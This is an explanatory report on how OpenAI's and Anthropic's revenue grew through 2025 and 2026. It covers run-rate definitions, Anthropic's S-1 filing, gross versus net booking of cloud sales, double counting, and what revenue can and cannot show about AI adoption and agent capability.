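# AI company revenue growth in 2025 as evidence of adoption and agent capability

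## How AI companies earn and report revenue

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are frontier developers, which means they train general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability. Both earn most of their money by selling access to their models. Their combined annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from about $6.5 billion to about $30 billion during 2025 and had passed $100 billion by August 2026. This growth may indicate that people use AI heavily and that it does useful work for them, but how strongly it supports those conclusions depends on what customers pay for and how the companies calculate the revenue they report.

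Anthropic is the easier of the two companies to study because it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. To do this in the United States, a company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its later amendments let outsiders see the company's accounts and compare them with three years of announcements, leaks and estimates.

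### What the companies sell

The simplest product is a subscription. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, an individual pays $20 a month for the basic paid version of Claude and $100 or $200 for plans with higher usage limits. Software companies that build Claude into their own products access the model through an interface known as an API and pay by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, and its Fable 5.1 model costs $10 and $50. Large organizations often pay for both subscriptions and usage. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat per month, with a minimum of 20 seats, and charges separately for usage at API rates.

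Customers can also buy Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). Anthropic reports no advertising revenue (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026), but OpenAI has begun testing ads in the cheaper versions of ChatGPT.

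Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use. Sacra puts consumption fees at $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions at $6.9 billion, or 21%. This split matters because an agent may call the model many times during a task, and every call uses tokens. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a code editor. For example, if a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug, it reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and produces a set of changes for the programmer to review.

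A hypothetical chatbot answer that takes 1,000 tokens of reading and 500 of writing costs 1.4 cents at Opus 5.5 prices. A hypothetical agent session that takes 5 million tokens of reading and 100,000 of writing costs $22 before any discount for reused text, or roughly 1,600 times as much. The same person may have started both, so spending can grow a great deal while the number of users stays flat. However, Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, so revenue in that period grew more slowly than usage did. The company expects the work it sells to get longer. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, describes its stated aim as millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments lasting weeks.

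### Run rate, recurring revenue and recognized revenue

Recognized revenue is what a company books for a completed period under accounting rules, which in the United States are called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). If a customer pays $240 on December 1 for a year's subscription, the company recognizes $20 in December and the rest month by month as it provides the service.

A run rate, or annualized revenue, is an estimate of how much a company would earn in a year if sales held at their latest pace. The crudest method multiplies the last month's revenue by 12. Annual recurring revenue is narrower because it leaves out one-off sales. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI companies' finances, finds both measures in reports about the industry and thinks they are probably similar for most AI companies.

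"Recurring" is an awkward word for usage-based revenue. A subscriber has agreed to a monthly fee, but a customer who pays by usage has usually not committed to buying anything the next month. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual." According to its accounts, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to recognize at the end of September 2026, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

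Anthropic defines its own run rate in the filing. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives the formula, which amounts to:

run rate = 13 × (consumption fees over the trailing 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Each 28-day window is exactly four weeks, so it always includes the same number of weekends, and 13 windows make 364 days. Suppose customers paid $5.5 billion for usage in the past four weeks and subscriptions bring in $0.8 billion a month. The run rate is then (13 × $5.5 billion) + (12 × $0.8 billion), or about $81 billion. This matches the total Anthropic reported for October 31, 2026, but the split between usage and subscriptions is invented for this example.

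Annualizing revenue from a short window magnifies anything unusual in it. In May 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) relayed an Axios story in which an unnamed consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because nobody had set usage limits for its employees. If the story is true, that spending added about $6 billion to the run rate for as long as it stayed in the window.

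Anthropic warns that run-rate revenue is not a substitute for GAAP revenue or a forecast, and that nobody outside the company has verified it. Holidays can affect the figure, and it can include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. The company estimated that customers in breach of its policies or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) quotes the company's warning about revenue in general: "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all."

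### Why a year's revenue is lower than the closing run rate

Take a company whose run rate starts the year at $1 billion and ends it at $9 billion, growing by the same percentage every day. After a fraction *t* of the year, the run rate in billions of dollars is 9 to the power *t*. The year's revenue is the area under that curve from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1:

(9 − 1) / ln 9 = 8 / 2.197 ≈ 3.6

So the company earns about $3.6 billion in a year that it finishes at an annual pace of $9 billion. The total is much lower than the final pace because the company reached that pace only in the last days of December, and at the end of June its pace was still $3 billion.

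Anthropic's run rate started and ended 2025 at nearly the same levels. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company earned $197 million in the last quarter of 2024. That is about $0.8 billion annualized, and since sales were rising quickly, the run rate at the turn of the year was probably close to $1 billion. Anthropic announced a run rate of about $9 billion for the end of 2025. Its recognized revenue for the year was $4.585 billion, about half of the closing run rate but a quarter more than the smooth curve gives.

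Anthropic's revenue exceeded the smooth curve because its run rate grew faster than the curve in the first part of the year and more slowly afterwards. It had reached $4 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, compared with $3.0 billion to $3.6 billion on the curve. In the third quarter the company recognized $1.382 billion in revenue, compared with $1.0 billion on the curve. Two companies could announce the same $9 billion run rate on December 31 and have very different revenue for the year. One that jumped to $9 billion in the first week of January and stayed there would book nearly $9 billion, while one that stayed at $1 billion until Christmas and then jumped would book little more than $1 billion.

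People do confuse run rate with recognized revenue. In March 2026 Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, stated in a court filing that the company's revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. Anthropic had just announced a run rate of $14 billion, and by the end of February it was $19 billion. flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed*, a blog post that builds on articles by the technology critic Ed Zitron, treated the sworn figure as proof that the public ones were false. According to a forum thread started by the user latinodev, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the $5 billion was GAAP revenue from 2023 through December 2025. The S-1 later confirmed this, with recognized revenue for those three years totaling $5.012 billion. A company growing that fast can truthfully report $5 billion in revenue to date and $14 billion a year at its current pace.

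### How far to trust each kind of source

Annual accounts in a share-offering filing deserve the most trust because an outside accounting firm audits them and the company is legally liable for false statements. However, the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notices that its contents may change and that the SEC has not ruled on their accuracy. By November 17, the company had reached its third amendment, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Auditors do not normally audit the quarterly figures in such a filing. The run rate appears in the same document without any outside check, so it deserves less trust than the audited accounts.

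Willison argues that Anthropic's announced run-rate figures are believable because the company published them alongside its fundraising. Lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud, he argues, and the filing would soon expose it. Epoch AI is slightly more cautious, noting that companies sometimes make false claims despite the legal risk. It labels each figure in its database "Confident" or "Likely" and advises against relying completely on any single one. Anthropic's announcements are fairly consistent with its accounts. It announced a run rate above $30 billion on April 6, 2026 and one above $47 billion in May, and its recognized revenue for April to June, multiplied by four, is $46 billion. However, companies choose when to make announcements, so they can publish a run rate after a good month and not after a bad one.

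The accuracy of leaked revenue figures depends on what the reporter saw. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) says Bloomberg obtained documents that put Anthropic's revenue at $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion for the second. The filing gave $4.731 billion and $11.555 billion. An earlier leak of the company's own second-quarter projection, $10.9 billion, was about 6% too low, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic's run-rate formula also leaked accurately. Willison reposted it in May from Reuters Breakingviews, which credited one person familiar with the matter. Other figures have equally thin sourcing and no such confirmation when they first circulate. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn* says Reuters got the $65 billion run rate for the end of July 2026 from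 a single unnamed person. All of these checks concern Anthropic, so they don't establish whether leaks about OpenAI are accurate.

Outside estimates rank last, mostly because they are seldom independent. Sacra estimated Anthropic's run rate at $80 billion for the end of October 2026, close to the $81 billion the company reported. But by then an estimator could extrapolate from a series of company announcements and leaks, so the agreement adds little to the credibility of the company's figure.

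### Breadth, depth and capability

Even when the revenue figure is accurate, people use it as a sign of three separate things: the breadth of adoption (the share of people or firms that use AI at all), the depth of adoption (how much each user or firm uses AI or spends on it), and capability (the range and difficulty of the tasks that the models can do).

Revenue is the number of paying customers (breadth) times the average amount each pays (depth), so a tenfold rise could come from ten times as many customers or from the same customers paying ten times as much. A developer with far more users can still earn less, as the two largest developers show. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, and Anthropic had about 40 million customers in September, yet Anthropic reported the higher run rate. Many people use ChatGPT without paying, while a programmer who keeps several agents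 running all day can spend more than hundreds of ordinary subscribers combined.

Anthropic's accounts mainly indicate high spending per customer. Just over 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 30, 2026, and together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, according to Sacra. That averages about $2.2 million per large customer, compared with about $230 for each of the others. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that there were 950 large customers a year earlier. The increase does not necessarily mean that more firms adopted AI, because an existing customer can join the group by spending more. Sacra also gives a net revenue retention of about 900%. On the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after counting those who had left.

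Revenue does not directly measure capability, so inferring one from the other requires an argument about why customers pay. Anthropic's sales offer some support for such an argument. According to Cape Fear Advisors, models Anthropic released in the six months to September 30 earned over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Customers evidently switch to new models quickly, which is consistent with their finding the improvements worth paying for, though some may simply use the version the vendor recommends.

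A single company's sales also depend on how its models compare with its rivals'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when the practical quality of its models was weaker relative to OpenAI's and others', and mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in summer. If the quality explanation is right, Anthropic's growth slowed partly because a competitor's models got better, and its revenue alone would have been a misleading guide to what AI could do. Adding Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue together partly solves this problem, since a customer who leaves one often goes to the other. But the combined figure still doesn't separate the effect of better models from diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to more users and uses, because even an unchanged model could earn more as more firms found work for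 it.

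## The revenue record in company accounts and press reports, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's sales were running at about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $1 billion. By the end of the year, they had reached about $20 billion and $9 billion respectively. Anthropic's accounts give its revenue by quarter, but OpenAI is still private, so most of its revenue figures are run rates that executives disclosed or that people with access to its finances gave to reporters.

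### Run rates during 2025

Epoch AI collected Anthropic's run rates for early 2025 from press reports and, in a separate analysis, put OpenAI at $13 billion in August. The Information, a technology news site, reported figures for both companies in July. OpenAI's closing figure comes from the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, and Anthropic announced its own. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, gives a combined opening figure of $6.5 billion for the two companies. Subtracting Anthropic's $1 billion leaves about $5.5 billion for OpenAI.

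| Date in 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | about $5.5 billion | | You and Bye, by subtraction |
| January 8 | | $875 million | Epoch AI |
| February 24 | | $1.2 billion | Epoch AI |
| March 11 | | $1.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| About June | | $3 billion | The Information |
| July | just over $10 billion | just over $4 billion | The Information |
| August | $13 billion | | Epoch AI |
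| End of December | about $20 billion | about $9 billion | Free Press Journal (OpenAI); company announcement, quoted by Willison (Anthropic) |

These figures are approximate. In its estimates, Epoch AI allows for an error of about 30% in either direction in a reported run rate and about two weeks in its date. Its two datasets also give different run rates for OpenAI at the end of 2023, $1.6 billion in one and $2 billion in the other.

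OpenAI does not publish accounts, so its 2025 revenue is less certain than Anthropic's. The Information reports that the company's goal for the year was $13 billion. If OpenAI's run rate rose smoothly between the dates in the table, it had revenue of about $11.5 billion. The same calculation for Anthropic gives about $4.1 billion, but its accounts show $4.585 billion, so the method was about 11% too low in the one case outsiders can check. If it was equally low for OpenAI, the company had revenue of about $13 billion. That is close to the goal, but the estimate relies on rounded figures and can't establish whether OpenAI met it.

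### Google, xAI and other developers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, was tiny by comparison. In February 2025 it planned to make $100 million a year, according to a Business Insider article that Epoch AI cites. You and Bye put it below $1 billion a year before the rocket company SpaceX acquired it. They say the same of every other company whose main business is developing models, including the Chinese labs and France's Mistral, as of late 2025 or 2026.

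Google is a much bigger gap in the record because it does not report its AI revenue separately. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, reported revenue of £1.5 billion (about $1.9 billion) for 2023, but this was payment from other parts of the group for research and development, so it is weak evidence of sales to customers. Epoch AI estimated Google's sales for 2023 and 2024 indirectly. It compared website visits, app users and app downloads for Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and assumed that Google earned about as much per unit of use as OpenAI and Anthropic. It allowed for that assumption to be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and its results differed from other public estimates by 48 to 85%.

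Even a perfect estimate of this kind would leave out the value of the AI that Google builds into its own products, such as the summaries at the top of its search results. Google Cloud's growth, which Ehsan reports as 103%, is no substitute because the division also rents out computing power, including to Anthropic.

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore understates what customers pay for frontier AI. Even so, You and Bye think the two companies make up most of that market. They cite an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting.

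### Anthropic's revenue by quarter

Rijo reports from the filing that Anthropic recognized $41 million of revenue in 2023, when it began selling its models. The total rose to $386 million the next year and $4.585 billion the year after. Revenue grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025.

Revenue in 2025 was $1.163 billion in the first half and $787 million in the second quarter, which leaves $376 million for the first quarter. Subtracting the first half and the third quarter's $1.382 billion from the annual total leaves $2.040 billion for the fourth quarter. The table starts with Cape Fear Advisors' figure for the last quarter of 2024.

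| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Increase in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $0.197 billion | | |
| Q1 2025 | $0.376 billion | 1.9-fold | $0.18 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787 billion | 2.1-fold | $0.41 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | 1.8-fold | $0.60 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion | 1.5-fold | $0.66 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | 2.3-fold | $2.69 billion |
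| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | 2.4-fold | $6.82 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | 1.5-fold | $5.40 billion |

The three quarters of 2026 add up to $33.24 billion, which matches the nine-month total from the prospectus reported in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

Anthropic's growth slowed through the second half of 2025. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that the company's run rate had grown 10-fold a year since passing $1 billion but only 7-fold a year since July 2025, and suggested that a slowdown might have begun. But the run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. One possible explanation, from You and Bye, is that coding agents became good enough for much wider use around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. The timing fits, but total revenue doesn't show which product caused the jump.

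Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 1.5-fold in both the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but the second slowdown went further. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the company still added slightly more dollars of revenue than it had the quarter before. In the third quarter of 2026, it added $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion. Price cuts explain only a small part of this. Anthropic estimates that they reduced revenue by $600 million, and with that revenue its growth would have been 1.52-fold instead of 1.47-fold. Growth of 1.47-fold every quarter would still increase revenue 4.6-fold in a year.

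Run rates show more precisely when growth slowed. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion on April 6, or about 46% a month, and kept growing at nearly that pace until it crossed $47 billion in May. It passed $65 billion at the end of July, according to Cyprus Mail (2026), which works out to roughly 13% a month. It grew only 4 or 5% a month in August and September, reaching about $71 billion on September 30, then grew 14% in October to $81 billion.

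Much of this pattern is hard to see in the quarterly accounts because a quarter's revenue is an average over three months. Third-quarter revenue was 1.5 times second-quarter revenue largely because sales had already risen a lot by July. In August and September, the run rate grew at a pace equivalent to only about 1.14-fold per quarter. The slowdown worried investors. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes Anthropic's chief financial officer and other executives briefing major investors on the company's finances to calm their concerns.

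### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's growth followed a different schedule. You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at about $55 billion at the end of March 2026. Anthropic accounted for about $30 billion of that, leaving about $25 billion for OpenAI. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, relays a Financial Times story about a presentation to prospective investors. OpenAI told them that its run rate was approaching $50 billion and had grown by 77% during the third quarter, which would put it at about $28 billion at the end of June.

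On these figures, OpenAI added about $3 billion to its run rate in the second quarter and about $22 billion in the third. According to Axios, co-founder Greg Brockman gave a figure of $40 billion in an internal message in August, which is between the run rates at the end of those two quarters. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports 50% growth between the second and third quarters. That is compatible with 77% if the 50% compares quarterly averages instead of end-of-quarter run rates.

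*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that OpenAI finished November at roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier. The sources blamed the flat revenue partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. According to Landymore, insiders also said that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI answered that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. Both statements could be true even if total revenue was flat in October and November, as reported.

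The $50 billion was about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, so the company had apparently hoped for a little over $60 billion. CFi.CN's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, adds that OpenAI had earlier promised investors more than $70 billion, but does not explain whether that promise counted revenue in the same way. It also reports that OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The reports describe a missed revenue target but no formal cut to the 2026 revenue estimate.

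OpenAI had its best quarter of the year while Anthropic's growth was slowing, and in October Anthropic sped up while OpenAI stalled. This fits Mowshowitz's suggestion that Anthropic lost ground when rival models improved, but nobody has shown that customers moved from one company to the other. The two companies' revenue could also rise and fall for separate reasons, since in mid-2025 OpenAI sold mainly ChatGPT subscriptions and Anthropic sold mainly API access.

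### How fast the two companies grew together

You and Bye add the two run rates together to remove the effect of Anthropic catching up with its rival. If a quantity grows *g*-fold in a year, then:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

Their growth rates convert as follows.

| Period | Combined run rate | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold | 7.4 months |
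| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| 2026, to August | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5-fold (annualized) | 4.1 months |

The combined run rate grew 3.5-fold between January and August, and the 7.5-fold figure for the year is based on that pace continuing until December. You and Bye note that growth might already have been slowing, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter but then took around four months to double again. They warn against taking such calculations literally because the dates and amounts are uncertain.

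The first row is also uncertain, because the combined figure for the start of 2024 appears to use $2 billion for OpenAI, while Epoch's other dataset has $1.6 billion. With the lower figure, the total would be about $1.7 billion and revenue would have grown 3.8-fold in 2024, doubling every 6.2 months. Growth would still have been faster in 2025 than in 2024, but by a smaller margin.

Growth in 2026 looks considerably different once later figures are included. At the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $50 billion, for a total of about $131 billion. The total had grown 4.4-fold in ten months, which is 5.9-fold at an annual rate and implies a doubling time of 4.7 months, still faster than in 2025. But most of the growth came before August. From then until the end of October, the total rose by only about 25%, which implies a doubling time of roughly eight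 or nine months, longer than in 2024.

Anthropic's share of the increase in the combined run rate rose from about a third in 2025 to about 70% in the first ten months of 2026. Its share would be somewhat smaller if it counted sales through cloud platforms the way OpenAI does, but a constant difference in accounting can't explain such a large change. The combined figure for 2026 therefore depends more than the 2025 figure on how much a limited number of Anthropic's business customers use its models.

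### Comparison with earlier technology companies

According to You and Bye, it is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to grow by over 100% a year. They quote Exponential View's observation that traditional software companies' growth usually jumps and then levels off within a year or two of their finding a product that many customers want. Large, mature technology companies have recently grown by 20 to 30% a year.

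Both AI companies are well above the 100% mark. Epoch AI calculated early in 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year, and Anthropic's 10-fold, since each passed $1 billion in annualized revenue. In April 2026, when Anthropic's run rate was about $30 billion, Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, wrote that he could not find a company "in any industry, in any era" that had grown so quickly at that size without acquisitions (quoted by Willison). His failure to find one is weaker evidence than a systematic search of company accounts would be, but it agrees with what You and Bye found.

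Such comparisons are weaker when they set an AI company's peak run rate against an older company's full-year revenue. Anthropic's accounts avoid this problem by reporting recognized revenue, which was $35.3 billion in the 12 months to September 30, 2026, up from $2.7 billion in the previous 12 months. Revenue therefore grew to about 13 times its earlier level from a starting point well above $1 billion, which is exceptional even without using run rates.

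OpenAI's history looks a little more like that of the older software companies, because its growth jumped and then leveled off. Epoch AI found that two successive growth rates fitted OpenAI's reported revenue better than one constant rate, even under a statistical criterion that penalizes the more complicated model. Revenue grew at 13.8-fold a year from March to December 2023, after OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions, and still grew at 3.2-fold a year from then until August 2025. From the end of 2025 to November 2026, it rose from about $20 billion to $50 billion, or 2.7-fold at an annual rate. This is slower than before but still above 100% growth a year, which is even rarer at that size.

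These comparisons show only how fast revenue grew. A company can grow quickly because its product is unusually useful, but also because customers can start spending large sums with little delay. A business with an existing Amazon or Google cloud account can buy Claude through it and pay by the token, whereas makers of older software often had to sell and install their products one customer at a time.

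### Press figures checked against the filing

Other leaks about Anthropic's revenue were nearly as accurate as Bloomberg's totals for the first half of 2026. In August, Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue had grown at least 14-fold in a year, and the filing implies 14.7-fold. On October 14 the Financial Times reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic revenue jumps to $16.8 billion in third quarter, FT reports* (Singh, 2026), and the accounts show about 1% more, $16.956 billion. The same story reported that Anthropic made a profit in the quarter, which is true only by the company's own adjusted measure. Ehsan reports that under standard accounting rules it made an operating loss of $567 million.

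Leaked run rates are harder to check because the accounts don't report monthly revenue, but the $65 billion figure for the end of July fits the accounts well. If annualized sales were $65 billion in July and $71 billion in September, with August halfway between, the average for the quarter was $68 billion. Recognized revenue for the quarter, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion.

Press figures for Anthropic's revenue in early 2025 were, if anything, too low. The three run rates reported from January to March ranged from $875 million to $1.4 billion, but the revenue Anthropic recognized that quarter was $1.5 billion annualized. Some of the reports were probably out of date when they appeared, as easily happens when sales double every few months. The figures from this period don't support the suspicion that Anthropic's run rates were inflated.

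The least reliable figures are those that mix up different measures. Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reports that investors expected Anthropic's 2026 revenue to reach $100 billion to $120 billion. Anthropic recognized $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so it would need at least $67 billion in the last three to reach that range, about four times its third-quarter revenue. The range is plausible only as a run rate for the end of December. Reaching the low end of the range on that measure would require growth of about 11% a month in November and December, somewhat less than in October.

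The filing implies that Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on September 30, 2026, so any claim that it had passed $100 billion that month is about 40% too high. The mistake is easy to make because the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI had passed $100 billion in August.

OpenAI's figures have varied even more, and there are no public accounts to check them against. In August 2026 the press widely reported a run rate of $68 billion, the same month that Brockman put it at $40 billion in his message. According to Wheatley, a source later told the Financial Times that the $68 billion included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's figure, while the newer figure of almost $50 billion was net. Investors had evidently not understood the difference. On the day the Financial Times published the lower figure, the Nasdaq stock index fell 1.25%,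 and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5%. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate.

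## How far reported revenue reflects independent demand

Independent demand is spending by customers who have no stake in the developer and buy its models because they find them useful. Bookkeeping choices, investors who are also customers, prices below cost and wasteful usage could each make headline revenue weaker evidence of such demand than it seems. The gap between the two figures for OpenAI, for example, came from accounting.

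### Gross and net booking

When a business buys $100 of Claude through its Amazon cloud account, Amazon collects the money, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic uses gross booking, recording the full $100 as revenue and the fee as an expense, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI uses net booking for certain partner sales, recording only its own share. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, puts that share at roughly 20 cents on the dollar. In 2025 Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google, or 16 cents on the dollar, according to a Reuters calculation based on a draft of the share-offering filing and relayed by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

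| $100 sale through a cloud company | Cloud company keeps | Developer keeps | Developer reports as revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about $16 | about $84 | $100 |
| OpenAI model | about $80 | about $20 | about $20 |

Under accounting rules, a seller that sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service is the "principal" and books the full amount customers pay, while one that supplies part of someone else's product books only its share of the revenue. Anthropic says it is the principal. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider when Microsoft's cloud sells OpenAI's models, so Microsoft presumably also has to cover the cost of running them from its much larger cut.

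Subtracting the fees Anthropic paid on its sales lowers its 2025 revenue by 8%, to $4.23 billion. OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. For 2025, that is true only if Anthropic is assumed to have kept 20% of the sales that carried those fees, which is OpenAI's share. This assumption would remove $1.7 billion, or 38% of the year's revenue, but Anthropic kept about 84% of those sales.

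The discount could be larger in 2026. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), so a fee of 16% would again come to about 8% of revenue. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* relays a report that Amazon has received about half of the gross profit on the Claude sales it handles. Such a fee rises with Anthropic's profit margin. Anthropic includes these fees in its spending on sales, marketing and partnerships, which Franzen puts at $3.17 billion for the half-year. Even if all of that had gone to cloud companies, net revenue would have been only 19% below the reported figure.

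The gross figure is arguably the better measure of demand because the customer spent $100 on the model. OpenAI's reported revenue therefore understates what customers pay for its products. The gap between its gross and net run rates was about $20 billion in October. If OpenAI keeps 20% of partner sales, those sales ran at about $25 billion a year, and its reported revenue included $5 billion of that.

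The combined run rate of about $131 billion at the end of October adds one company's gross revenue to the other's net revenue. By rough conversion, the total would be about $151 billion if both companies reported gross revenue and $115 billion to $125 billion if both reported net. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董) cites a Bloomberg report that investors tried to restate the two companies' figures and concluded that they lacked the information to do so accurately.

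Anthropic's revenue growth is only slightly higher when revenue is counted before subtracting cloud companies' fees. Including the fees raises growth because those companies handled a larger share of sales in 2025 (47%) than in 2024 (32%). PYMNTS puts the 2024 fees at only $1.3 million. After subtracting each year's fees, revenue grew 11.0-fold in 2025 instead of 11.9-fold.

### Double counting

Many people use AI models through another company's product. Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for a coding tool, and the tool's maker pays Anthropic $12 of that to use Claude. The toolmaker reports $20 of revenue and Anthropic reports $12. Adding the two gives $32, although the programmer spent only $20.

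This double counting affects totals for the whole industry, but not the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which includes the $12 once and excludes the toolmaker's $20. To measure the wider market, an analyst must subtract payments between AI companies. Exponential View did this to reach its estimate of about $175 billion for June 2026, which You and Bye cite. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of a little over $80 billion at the time, nearly half of the market on this estimate.

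Other data suggest that double counting among start-ups is small. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* summarizes an analysis by The Information of 34 leading AI start-ups with close to $80 billion in combined annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had 89% of it, which leaves about $9 billion for the other 32 companies. Even if those companies had spent all their revenue on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, double counting would have inflated the total by only that amount. The sample leaves out large software companies such as Microsoft, which also build these models into their products.

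### Investment loops

Cloud companies have invested heavily in AI developers that are also among their biggest customers. Critics call these deals circular because the investor's money comes back to it as sales. A purchase counts as revenue for the seller, so these deals add to a developer's revenue only when the cloud company buys from the developer.

If Amazon buys $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's cloud, Amazon's revenue rises by $5 billion. Anthropic's revenue doesn't change, because money from selling shares is not revenue. EconoTimes reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Most of that $110 billion will have to come from sources other than Amazon's investment, such as Anthropic's customers.

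Such loops are a good reason to doubt that cloud companies' AI sales reflect independent demand. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. OpenAI accounts for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. But some of this money originally came from independent customers, since the $24.1 billion includes a share of OpenAI's own sales.

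Some suppliers offer shares to developers that buy from them. In September 2026 the internet infrastructure company Akamai gave Anthropic a warrant, a right to buy its shares at a fixed price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *What the Next Billion Costs* that the warrant covers about 5% of Akamai's common shares. Anthropic earns the right in stages, first by paying for computing it has already ordered and then by ordering up to $9 billion more. The warrant works like a discount on computing, so it may lower Anthropic's costs but adds nothing to its revenue.

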